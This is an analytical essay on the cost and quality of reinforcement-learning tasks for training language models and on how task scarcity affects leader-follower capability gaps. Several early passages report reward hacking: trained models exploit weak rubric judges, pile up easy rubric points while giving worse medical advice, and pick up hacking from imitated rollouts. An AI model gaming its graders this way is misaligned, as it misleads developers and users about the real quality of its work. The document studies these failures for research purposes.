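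Office work varies the most in how easily it can be checked. Huxiu contrasts entering invoices, where a program can compare dates and amounts, with arranging a business trip from a vague request. An email system may confirm that a message was sent even if it went to the wrong person or was missing its attachment. Some office tasks need rubrics with 40 or 50 items, and a few need more than 100.

Some research has a clear measure, such as how fast a program can train a small language model, but judging whether a new hypothesis is worth pursuing is much harder. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect training on long tasks in which a model acts in an environment, so there is the least public evidence about the kind of work that developers increasingly want models to do.

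### Rubrics and models as judges

The main criticism of model judges is that they accept too many wrong answers, in ways that a model can learn to exploit. On one set of math problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model judge had a false-accept rate of 33.6%, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine frontier judges provided about as much independent information as two.

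*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the data vendor Scale AI, shows that a weak judge's decisions can become less reliable as training goes on. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Three frontier models checked the judge's decisions to credit rubric criteria it had not credited earlier in training. With the weak judge, the share of those decisions that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

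On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Many of the judges' errors were simple, such as giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. But frontier models that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with the strong judge, because the rubrics rewarded completeness and didn't sufficiently cover accuracy and concision.

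*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), based partly on work at ByteDance, found a similar problem in how rubric points are added up. A model can make up for missing the most important advice by collecting many easy points. Training a model with 4 billion weights on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score on criteria specific to each case from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

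Revised rubrics grouped related criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met all of them, and added conditions that cancelled a group's credit. These changes raised the case-specific score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Judges that saw no rubric did prefer the trained model's creative writing, so rubric training does not always do harm. But a higher rubric score can accompany worse advice, which is a reason for caution about the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

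### What followers can copy

Much of this know-how is public. Followers can read how to group rubric criteria, repair imitation websites and search for exploits, and some of the code is available. They can also download a good judge. In the Scale AI study, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited a medical criterion in 4.8% of its verdicts, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. But GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than the weak judge, so a follower short of compute may be tempted to use a worse one.

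Leading developers and data vendors have more experience than trailing developers with how training goes wrong at scale. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Alibaba's Qwen models, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion weights. Developers of frontier models can see which exploits stronger models find, and have little reason to publish them all. Barber and Denain report that customers of the large data vendors pay partly for quality control and supervision, and that some developers build environments in-house to keep their training priorities confidential.

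Followers that imitate other models' rollouts also risk picking up reward hacking from them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which only 1.2% of the rollouts used for imitation contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering out the hacked rollouts prevented this, but filtering requires a verifier that can recognise them.

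A follower that knows how to check tasks also needs people to do the checking. If it gave each of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks the six expert reviews that OpenAI gave each of its 138 problems, it would need about 128,000 reviews. OpenAI's second audit suggests a way to reduce this labour. An automated filter narrowed 731 tasks to 286, and five engineers then reviewed each of the 286.

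## How does spending on tasks compare with spending on compute?

Good tasks are expensive because experts have to write and check them. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard from people in the industry were between $200 and $2,000 a task. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and such prices are mainly for especially complex software engineering. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, costs about $300,000.

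### What the prices cover

A developer buys a website copy once and can reuse it for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel, but even 300 would cost only about $6 million. The tasks can easily cost more than the software. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2.3 million. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which would raise the total to roughly $10 million. Quotes of $300,000 and $10 million for an environment may therefore refer to the same software.

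Most contracts are smaller than that, at six or seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $1 million contract buys 1,000 tasks. Xiaomi's 90,000 coding tasks would cost $90 million at that price, which helps explain why developers extract so many coding tasks automatically from public repositories.

The best tasks seem to have become more expensive. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's report, said in July 2026 that high-quality software engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000 each. The tasks may also have become longer and harder, so this doesn't show that the same task now costs more.

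When the environment is a real laboratory, a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Kourabi and Patel. If each rollout required one $1,000 experiment, a group of 64 rollouts would cost $64,000 before any spending on chips.

### How much compute a task uses

A developer that trains on a bad task wastes the compute used for training as well as the money it paid for the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the amount of compute wasted. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks and so benefits if developers pay more for them.

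In August 2025, by their account, a rollout on a frontier task averaged about 100,000 tokens. Rollouts were getting about five times longer each year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for the output of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Their reason was that a developer could sell the same computing time to customers instead of using it for training. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model. The cost of using one task in one training run is then

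$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

Developers use a task in several experimental and production runs. Erdil and colleagues assumed five runs, for a lifetime compute cost of $2,400 per task. With the shorter rollouts of 2025, the same calculation gives $96 a run, or $480 over five runs. This is close to the $500 that they then considered a sensible minimum price for a task.

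They concluded that developers should raise spending on tasks and compute in proportion, and likened training on a $100 task with $2,400 of compute to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. But the calculation shows only how much compute a bad task can waste, not how much quality an extra $1,000 spent on a task buys. Without knowing that, a developer cannot tell whether to spend $500 or $5,000 on a task.

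Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, in his Redwood Research post, is much lower than Mechanize's, at $10 to $1,000 per task. He put a long rollout at $0.10 to $1 and the number of rollouts per task at 100 to 1,000. The estimates differ because Mechanize puts the cost of each rollout at $7.50. As a commenter pointed out, Mechanize's five runs of 64 make 320 rollouts, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt gave a lower figure mainly because developers also train on many smaller tasks, which need fewer tokens, and because the prices they charge customers can easily be three times what the computing costs them. The table applies these corrections in turn, using 320 rollouts throughout. The shortest length, 20,000 tokens, is Mechanize's figure for a typical attempt at SWE-bench Verified.

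| Tokens per rollout | Price per million tokens | Cost per rollout | Cost of 320 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $15 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $2.50 | $800 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $160 |
| 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 | $32 |

Removing the markup cuts the estimate to a third, and the length of the rollouts accounts for the rest of the difference. Neither estimate suits every task. The same commenter noted that hard software tasks often use millions of tokens. At 2 million tokens per rollout and $5 per million tokens, 320 rollouts cost $3,200 before any markup, which is more than Mechanize's estimate. Greenblatt accepted that considering only the hardest software tasks would close much of the gap.

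Whether to include the markup in the cost of training compute depends on whether the developer could have sold that compute. A developer that turns customers away for lack of chips gives up the full sale price of the compute it uses for training, while one with idle chips gives up much less.

Mechanize also predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Greenblatt thought this overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, though he found it more plausible for some high-quality ones. Prices reported since then fit Greenblatt's view better. Some of the best tasks cost far more than Mechanize predicted, but most still cost $2,000 or less, according to Barber and Denain's later interviews.

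### When a better task is worth its price

How much a developer should pay for quality depends on how much compute it will spend on each task. Suppose it can buy a $500 task that has a 60% chance of being valid, or a $1,500 task that has a 95% chance. A valid task is one that a model can complete and that the verifier scores correctly. If the developer trains on every task it buys, the cost of each valid one is

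$$\frac{\text{price of a task} + \text{compute spent on it}}{\text{share of tasks that are valid}}$$

With $2,400 of compute per task, the total cost per valid task is $4,833 for cheap tasks ($2,900 / 0.6) and $4,105 for expensive ones ($3,900 / 0.95). With $480 of compute per task, cheap tasks have the lower cost per valid task.

| Compute per task | Cost per valid task at $500 and 60% | Cost per valid task at $1,500 and 95% |
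|---|---|---|
| $160 | $1,100 | $1,747 |
| $480 | $1,633 | $2,084 |
| $1,214 | $2,857 | $2,857 |
| $2,400 | $4,833 | $4,105 |

The two tasks cost the same at about $1,214 of compute. Mechanize's figure of $2,400 is above that point and Greenblatt's whole range is below it, so at these prices, which task a developer should buy depends on who is right about rollouts.

A follower that spends less on compute for each task may therefore be right to buy cheaper tasks. Some followers probably do spend less. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute could also train on a fifth as many tasks and spend $2,400 on compute for each, and then it should buy the better tasks. If it cannot get more chips at the market price, computing time is worth more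 to it than that price, so it has another reason to buy better tasks and waste less of that time.

The calculation also assumes that an invalid task only wastes compute, but training on a task whose verifier rewards bad work can make the model worse. With $480 of compute per task, the expensive task is the better buy if each invalid task does more than about $734 of additional damage. A follower with little compute still has reason to pay for a verifier that resists reward hacking.

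Checking tasks before training has the opposite effect. If a developer could identify every invalid task at no cost, it would spend compute only on valid ones. Its purchase costs would be $833 for each valid cheap task and $1,579 for each valid expensive one, so the cheap task would be the better buy at any level of compute. Real checks cost money and miss some faults, but a few minutes of automated work can remove many of them, as it did for the repaired websites in the previous section. The premium for an expensive task is therefore worth paying mainly to avoid faults that such checks miss, such as a test that accepts a subtly wrong repair.

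### What developers spend in total

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending of about $19 billion on compute for research and development, and concluded that developers would still spend far more on compute than on environments.

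Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on reinforcement-learning environments, six months of that spending would equal about 6% of its compute and infrastructure spending for the half-year, and at most 11% of the R&D part.

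That $1 billion was a figure under discussion, and Anthropic may have spent much more or less. Its compute bill has also kept growing, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Environment spending would have had to grow quickly just to remain the same share of compute spending.

Data vendors' revenue gives another indication of total spending on tasks. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Handshake's revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year.

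Together these three vendors were taking in roughly $4 billion a year, but some of that was for services other than RL tasks, such as human grading of model answers. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so much of this spending goes to expert labour. The $4 billion leaves out smaller vendors and the developers' own staff. For comparison, Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure also covers more than environments.

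The highest estimate is from SemiAnalysis, which expected the leading AI developers' combined data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. That is only a little over half of what OpenAI alone was projected to spend on R&D compute. By all of these estimates, developers spend far less on tasks than on compute, though several billion dollars a year is no longer a small sum.

It is harder to tell whether spending on tasks is keeping up with spending on compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it was a year earlier, while Mercor's revenue was only 1.7 times its level a year earlier. But Handshake's AI-training revenue grew about a hundredfold in a year, from an annual rate of $5–10 million. Handshake may have taken some of that business from other vendors.

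### How a cheap input can hold up progress

If tasks limit progress and cost much less than compute, one would expect developers to buy more of them. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, more than five times the number of Xiaomi's coding tasks. A leading developer that spends tens of billions on compute could afford that.

A developer cannot quickly turn more money into more good tasks. Suppose it orders a million tasks at $1,000 each, and each takes an expert ten hours. That is 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year. Someone has to recruit these people, teach them which tasks are difficult for a model, and reject their bad work. If each task also needs two hours of independent checking, the developer needs another 1,000 people who can recognise a flawed task.

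Barber and Denain's interviewees described this problem on a smaller scale. One researcher said it was hard to find people to oversee the work, to keep contractors motivated and to make sure they weren't just having a language model do it. A founder said the company couldn't earn more because it was hard to make more tasks at the required quality. If so, customers were willing to buy more good tasks at current prices than the company could make.

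Paying more does not immediately solve this, partly because buyers cannot easily judge quality before they buy. A higher price attracts more sellers, but some of them will deliver buggy websites or weak tests. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and it has had to build a platform to manage its vendors. Chips are much more standardised, and Downing reports that Anthropic has signed about $800 billion in chip contracts. New data centres take time to build too, but a buyer of environments has to check each one for a misleading definition of success.

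Greenblatt forecast that spending on environments would be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because the industry had an established way to buy more compute but no comparable way to scale up environments. On his account, low spending on tasks is partly due to the difficulty of scaling them, so it isn't evidence that tasks don't matter.

Spending would also be low if additional tasks were not worth much. Unfilled orders and rising prices for tasks of the same quality would suggest a shortage of good tasks instead. The founder's account suggests unfilled demand, but it comes from a seller, and the reported rise in top prices may reflect harder tasks. Handshake's growth shows that at least one vendor could expand very quickly, but revenue doesn't measure the quality of its tasks. A shortage of good tasks is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how severe it is.

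If the shortage is real, a leader with ten times a follower's budget cannot immediately buy ten times as many good tasks. A leader that began earlier may still have a larger stock of tasks and reviewers with more experience. But Greenblatt expects advances in making training data to be less useful for models several years later than other algorithmic advances are, so part of that head start may not last.

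## When would scarce tasks weaken the link between compute ratios and capability gaps?

A leader with ten times a follower's compute but only twice its tasks may get much less than ten times the benefit. How much less depends on how well compute can replace tasks, for instance by running more rollouts on each one. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which a cost-minimising buyer changes the ratio of two inputs it uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If the price of compute halved relative to that of tasks, a developer would use about 1.4 times as much compute per task at an elasticity of 0.5, and four times as much at an elasticity of 2. Inputs are called complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

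### A model with two inputs

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that progress from RL depends on compute $C$ and the task stock $E$ through an effective input $F$:

$$F(C,E) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, and the two inputs have equal weights. If neither input can replace the other ($\sigma$ near zero), $F$ is the smaller of $C$ and $E$. If $\sigma = 1$, $F$ is the square root of $C \times E$. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, $F$ is their average.

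The follower has one unit each of compute and tasks, so its effective input is 1, and the ratio of the leader's effective input to the follower's equals the leader's effective input. If the leader has ten units of compute and two of tasks, that ratio is 2, √20 or 6, depending on the elasticity.

| Leader's compute | Leader's tasks | No substitution | Elasticity of one | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
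| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 17 | 20 |

Scarce tasks therefore narrow the gap only if the leader's advantage in tasks is smaller than its advantage in compute. If the leader has ten times as much of both, its overall advantage is ten-fold at any elasticity, even if both developers are so short of tasks that they would pay a great deal for more. If it has ten times the compute and 30 times the tasks, the task stock can only add to its lead.

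### From ratios to months

If effective input grows by a factor $g$ each year, an effective ratio of $R$ is a lead of $12 \ln R / \ln g$ months. With four-fold growth, ratios of 10, 4.5 and 2 are leads of about 20, 13 and 6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports faster growth in the compute used to train frontier language models (five-fold a year since 2020) and slower growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips (2.5-fold a year). The 20-month lead is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a ten-fold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

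The growth rate matters a lot, and four-fold may be too low because algorithms also improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by roughly three or four each year. Combined with five-fold annual growth in training compute, that gives 15- to 20-fold annual growth in effective compute. Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research post that a four-fold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress, which implies about 16-fold growth a year.

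| Growth in effective input per year | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 4.5 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 20 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Catching up may be faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training compute needed to match a capability level another model had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's old level in seven to ten months without adding chips. That is closer to the average seven-month lag Epoch AI measures for Chinese models. But followers can copy methods and train on leaders' outputs, so this rate may not apply to progress at the frontier.

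The stock of tasks may also grow more slowly than compute. If progress depended only on tasks, a two-fold lead in tasks would put the leader six months ahead if the stock grew four-fold a year, and a year ahead if it doubled. If the stock grew by less than about 50% a year, the same two-fold lead would put the leader more than 20 months ahead, which is further than a ten-fold compute lead would if only compute mattered. A severe shortage of tasks can therefore shrink the gap in effective input and still leave the follower far behind in time.

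The ratio must also compare developers, not countries. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, America has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months. If compute grows four-fold a year, a five-fold ratio would correspond to a 14-month lead. The scenario's lead is shorter because American compute remains split among many companies, while China concentrates much of its compute in one project.

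### How much weight do tasks deserve?

Equal weighting is probably the assumption that favours followers the most. When the elasticity is one, a cost-minimising developer divides its spending between the inputs in proportion to their weights. The spending figures in the previous section suggest that tasks get closer to 5% of spending than 50%. With a weight of 5% on tasks, the leader with ten times the compute and twice the tasks has an effective ratio of 9.2 instead of 4.5, and a lead of 19 months instead of 13.

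Spending on tasks understates their value if good ones are scarce. If tasks and compute cannot replace each other at all, the scarcer one sets the limit, regardless of the weight each is given. But a developer that trails in compute and expects scarce tasks to halve a ten-fold gap is assuming either that tasks are worth far more than developers spend on them or that compute is a very poor replacement for tasks.

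The model covers only progress from RL. A leader can use its extra compute to pretrain a larger model or to run more experiments, and a shortage of RL tasks does not directly limit either. The leader may therefore remain more capable overall even if both developers benefit equally from RL.

A count of tasks also doesn't show how varied they are. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 64 coding environments built from a single repository and another on 64 built from eight, with the same compute. On repositories that neither model had seen, the first solved 18.0% of the problems and the second 26.1%. A leader with ten times as many tasks from the same few repositories may therefore have much less than ten times the useful stock.

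Returns also diminish as the stock of tasks grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised a model's average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose sharply up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. Two developers with very different task stocks could therefore have fairly similar models if both were past the point where gains slow.

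### Money, generated tasks and copies

So far the stocks of compute and tasks have been fixed, but developers choose how to divide their budgets between them. If two developers pay the same prices and have the same $F$, the cheapest mix is the same for both, whatever their budgets. A leader with ten times the money then buys ten times as much of each, and the gap is tenfold. If leaders raise spending on both together, as Erdil and colleagues advise, and can find enough good tasks, followers don't benefit from compute and tasks being complements.

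Scarcity helps the follower only if each additional task costs the leader more than the last. Suppose the total cost of tasks rises with the square of their number, because each additional expert is harder to find and supervise. A leader that spends ten times as much as the follower then gets about 3.2 times as many tasks. With ten times the compute too, its effective ratio is 3.2 if compute and tasks cannot substitute for each other, 5.6 at an elasticity of substitution of one, and 6.6 if they are perfect substitutes. The ratio of 5.6 gives a lead of 15 months, compared with 20 if task costs, like chip costs, rose in proportion to quantity.

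Developers can also use compute to make tasks. If they could do so without limit, the task ratio would approach the compute ratio, and the leader would regain its full advantage. He, Chen and colleagues put the cost of generating an environment with a language model at about $4, so even a follower can afford thousands. Testing each one by measuring its pass rate over 64 rollouts at $0.50 each would cost another $32, so a leader can test many more candidates than a follower.

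Generated environments were not as good as real ones, though. In a half-and-half mixture, each generated environment was worth about 60–70% of a real one. When He, Chen and colleagues kept the total number fixed and replaced more of the real environments with generated ones, performance fell 5% below the all-real level once generated ones outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. Compute can make up for much of a shortage of real environments, but in these experiments it could not replace them entirely.

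Finally, a developer can copy and reuse a task at almost no cost, which favours whoever trains on it more. If a follower pays $2,000 for a task and runs 320 rollouts, the task costs $6.25 per rollout. A leader that runs 3,200 rollouts pays about $0.63 per rollout for the same task.

A leader can also reuse tasks, so it needs fewer new ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on smaller and smaller sets of math problems, repeating each set to keep the total amount of training the same. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm. Using each one 100 times made the models overfit, meaning they did worse on new problems.

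Reusing tasks helps the leader less when the follower already repeats its own tasks often. If the follower uses each math problem twice, a leader with the same problems and ten times the compute can use each one 20 times and stay within the harmless range. If the follower already uses each problem 20 times, the leader would have to use each one 200 times, well past the point where Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. Their models gained very little on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at a logic puzzle. Reuse can therefore make up for having few problems of one kind, but not for lacking other kinds altogether.

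Cheap copying can help followers too, because a vendor can sell the same task to both a leader and a follower unless the leader pays extra for an exclusive deal. The task ratio is one for shared tasks, but the leader can still do more training on them.

### Who gains from better tasks?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up for the shortfall by using compute more efficiently. It mainly argues that an efficiency gain closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a new algorithm doubles what every developer gets from a chip, the leaders keep their ten-fold advantage.

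Epoch AI doubts that followers can catch up by inventing better methods. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, and leaders can run more of them. Leaders also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from developers with plenty of compute, although followers have a stronger reason to try risky ideas that save compute.

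Copying does not favour followers much either, because leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models, and a follower that copies a method must still train a new model while the leader moves on. This applies even when copying is fast, as when academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Training on a leader's outputs favours followers more, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a ten-fold gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own RL environments, because imitation alone is unlikely to teach a model to reason well in many settings.

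The result of the same test is less obvious for tasks, because an equal gain may not help both sides equally. The table starts with a leader that has ten times the follower's compute and twice its tasks, and shows the effective ratio after each change.

| Change | No substitution | Elasticity of one | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Only the follower doubles its tasks | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
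| Both double their tasks | 4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Only the leader doubles its tasks | 4 | 6.3 | 7 |

If compute cannot replace tasks, doubling both developers' task stocks widens the gap from 2 to 4, because the leader had compute sitting idle for lack of tasks and the follower did not. A free public collection of good environments, or a cheap way to generate them, could then help the leader more, even though both have equal access. The same doubling leaves the gap unchanged if the elasticity of substitution between compute and tasks is one, and narrows it if the elasticity is higher.

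More tasks help the follower only if it has the compute to train on them, or if tasks can partly replace that compute. If tasks can't replace any compute, doubling the follower's stock of tasks has no effect in this example. The follower is better off if tasks stay hard for the leader to get than if they become plentiful for everyone. This weakens the argument that followers can keep up by building, buying or generating more tasks, since leaders can get tasks in many of the same ways.

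### What is known about the elasticity

None of the available estimates measures the elasticity between compute and tasks at a frontier developer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated a related elasticity, between research compute and human labour. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how much more compute per employee these companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

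Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and labour, which makes the two strong substitutes. But frontier experiments need more compute as models grow, so a single experiment had become more expensive even though computing had become much cheaper. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that compute and labour are near-perfect complements.

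We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant over the whole period, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

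Even a reliable estimate would apply poorly to tasks. Whitfill and Wu's labour figure covers a company's whole staff, and they model better algorithms as the output. Unlike an hour of a researcher's time, a task can be reused in many training runs. Their data also end in 2024, only months after OpenAI released o1, so they cover almost none of the current market for environments.

More recent work still relies on assumptions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between different AI research tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He takes the figure from an existing economic model of automation and notes that published estimates for compute and labour range from perfect complements to substitutes.

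Research on pretraining gives elasticities a little below one. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a well-known scaling law to calculate an elasticity of about 0.76 between model size and training data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets the elasticity between compute and data at about 0.83, also citing scaling laws.

These values depend heavily on the shape of the formula. The scaling law expresses a model's error as a sum of terms, one for each input, and each term shrinks as its input grows. If both terms shrink with the same exponent $\alpha$, the elasticity is $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is below one for any positive $\alpha$. A researcher who fits such a formula will therefore always find that the inputs are complements, and the data determine only how far below one the elasticity is.

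He, Chen and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to addressing the question about tasks. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion weights and varied one input at a time. The error from having too little of an input fell as a power of the amount of that input. For an 8-billion-weight model on math and code, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts on the same task. Doubling the number of environments thus removes about 25% of the error from having too few of them, while doubling the rollouts per task removes about 7% of the error from having too few rollouts. Environments had the highest exponent and rollouts the lowest in all 21 settings they tried.

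Without an interaction term, these exponents imply an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.9 between environments and rollouts. In the two-input model, a leader with ten times the compute and twice the tasks would then have an effective ratio of 3.9 to 4.3, slightly below the 4.5 at an elasticity of one. He, Chen and colleagues also added up separate terms, so the same warning applies. They found that new tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments, which suggests that some parts of the task stock are harder to replace than the simple formula implies.

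They also compared ways of allocating the same budget. A 14-billion-weight model solved 51.3% of test problems when they spread the budget across environments, tasks and rollouts, and 42.9% when they put nearly all of it into rollouts. Using the better mix was equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute. This would help a follower whose rival allocates its budget badly, but the gain is far less than tenfold, and a leader can adopt the better mix too.

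The elasticity may also fall as compute grows. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. A developer with little compute can make up for missing tasks by running more rollouts per problem, but one with much more may already be past the point where this helps.

Within the range these small experiments suggest, the elasticity matters less than the task ratio. At an elasticity of 0.8, a leader with ten times the follower's compute has an effective ratio of 4.1 if it has twice as many tasks, 7.0 if five times as many, and 10 if ten times as many.

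## Can followers build environments themselves?

Chinese developers already build many of their own environments, partly because they have found little worth buying in China. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, visited Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and several others in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports being told that the domestic data industry was relatively poor in quality and that it was often better to do the work in-house. Researchers spend a meaningful part of their time making environments, and ByteDance and Alibaba can have in-house labelling teams to help.

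The developers Lambert met were also desperate for more Nvidia chips, and he concluded that the shortage limits everyone's progress. If he is right, building more environments may help these developers less than one would hope, because training on them also takes compute.

The shortage may hurt RL less than pretraining, though. Generating rollouts is inference, the same work chips do to serve customers, and Lambert heard good things about Huawei's chips for inference. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, guess that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often for inference and sometimes for post-training, but rarely for pretraining large models.

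Waiting for chips can free people to work on data. According to Huxiu, researchers at Chinese developers may label data while their group waits its turn to use the chips. An insider said that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers do data-related work and very few study algorithms.

Lambert's account rests on conversations during one short trip. Job postings could be a more systematic check, but Wu and colleagues sort postings mainly by product and business area and do not count jobs in data or environments. They find that five of the six companies they studied, all but MiniMax, advertise jobs in coding models or coding agents. Chinese postings ask for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American developers. Part of that gap comes from counting campus recruitment as zero years. Among postings that state a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4.

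### What followers have built

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model to act as an agent on about 85,000 tasks, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) divides into four kinds.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by a model |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real repositories | GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebooks | Existing problems |
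| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments | Written by a model |

For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and their fixes from GitHub and filtered them. A model then installed the software that each repository needed. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. This check can miss overly strict tests like those in SWE-bench Verified. Buying the resulting 24,667 tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million at the prices Barber and Denain heard, which were $200 to $2,000 a task.

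The general tasks, which are closest to office work, make up only 5% of the total. DeepSeek also took its instructions from the internet or had a model write them, rather than using requests from real users. That may matter, because real requests are often vaguer than those a task writer would think of. By the time of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek was collecting records of real work from its employees and partners.

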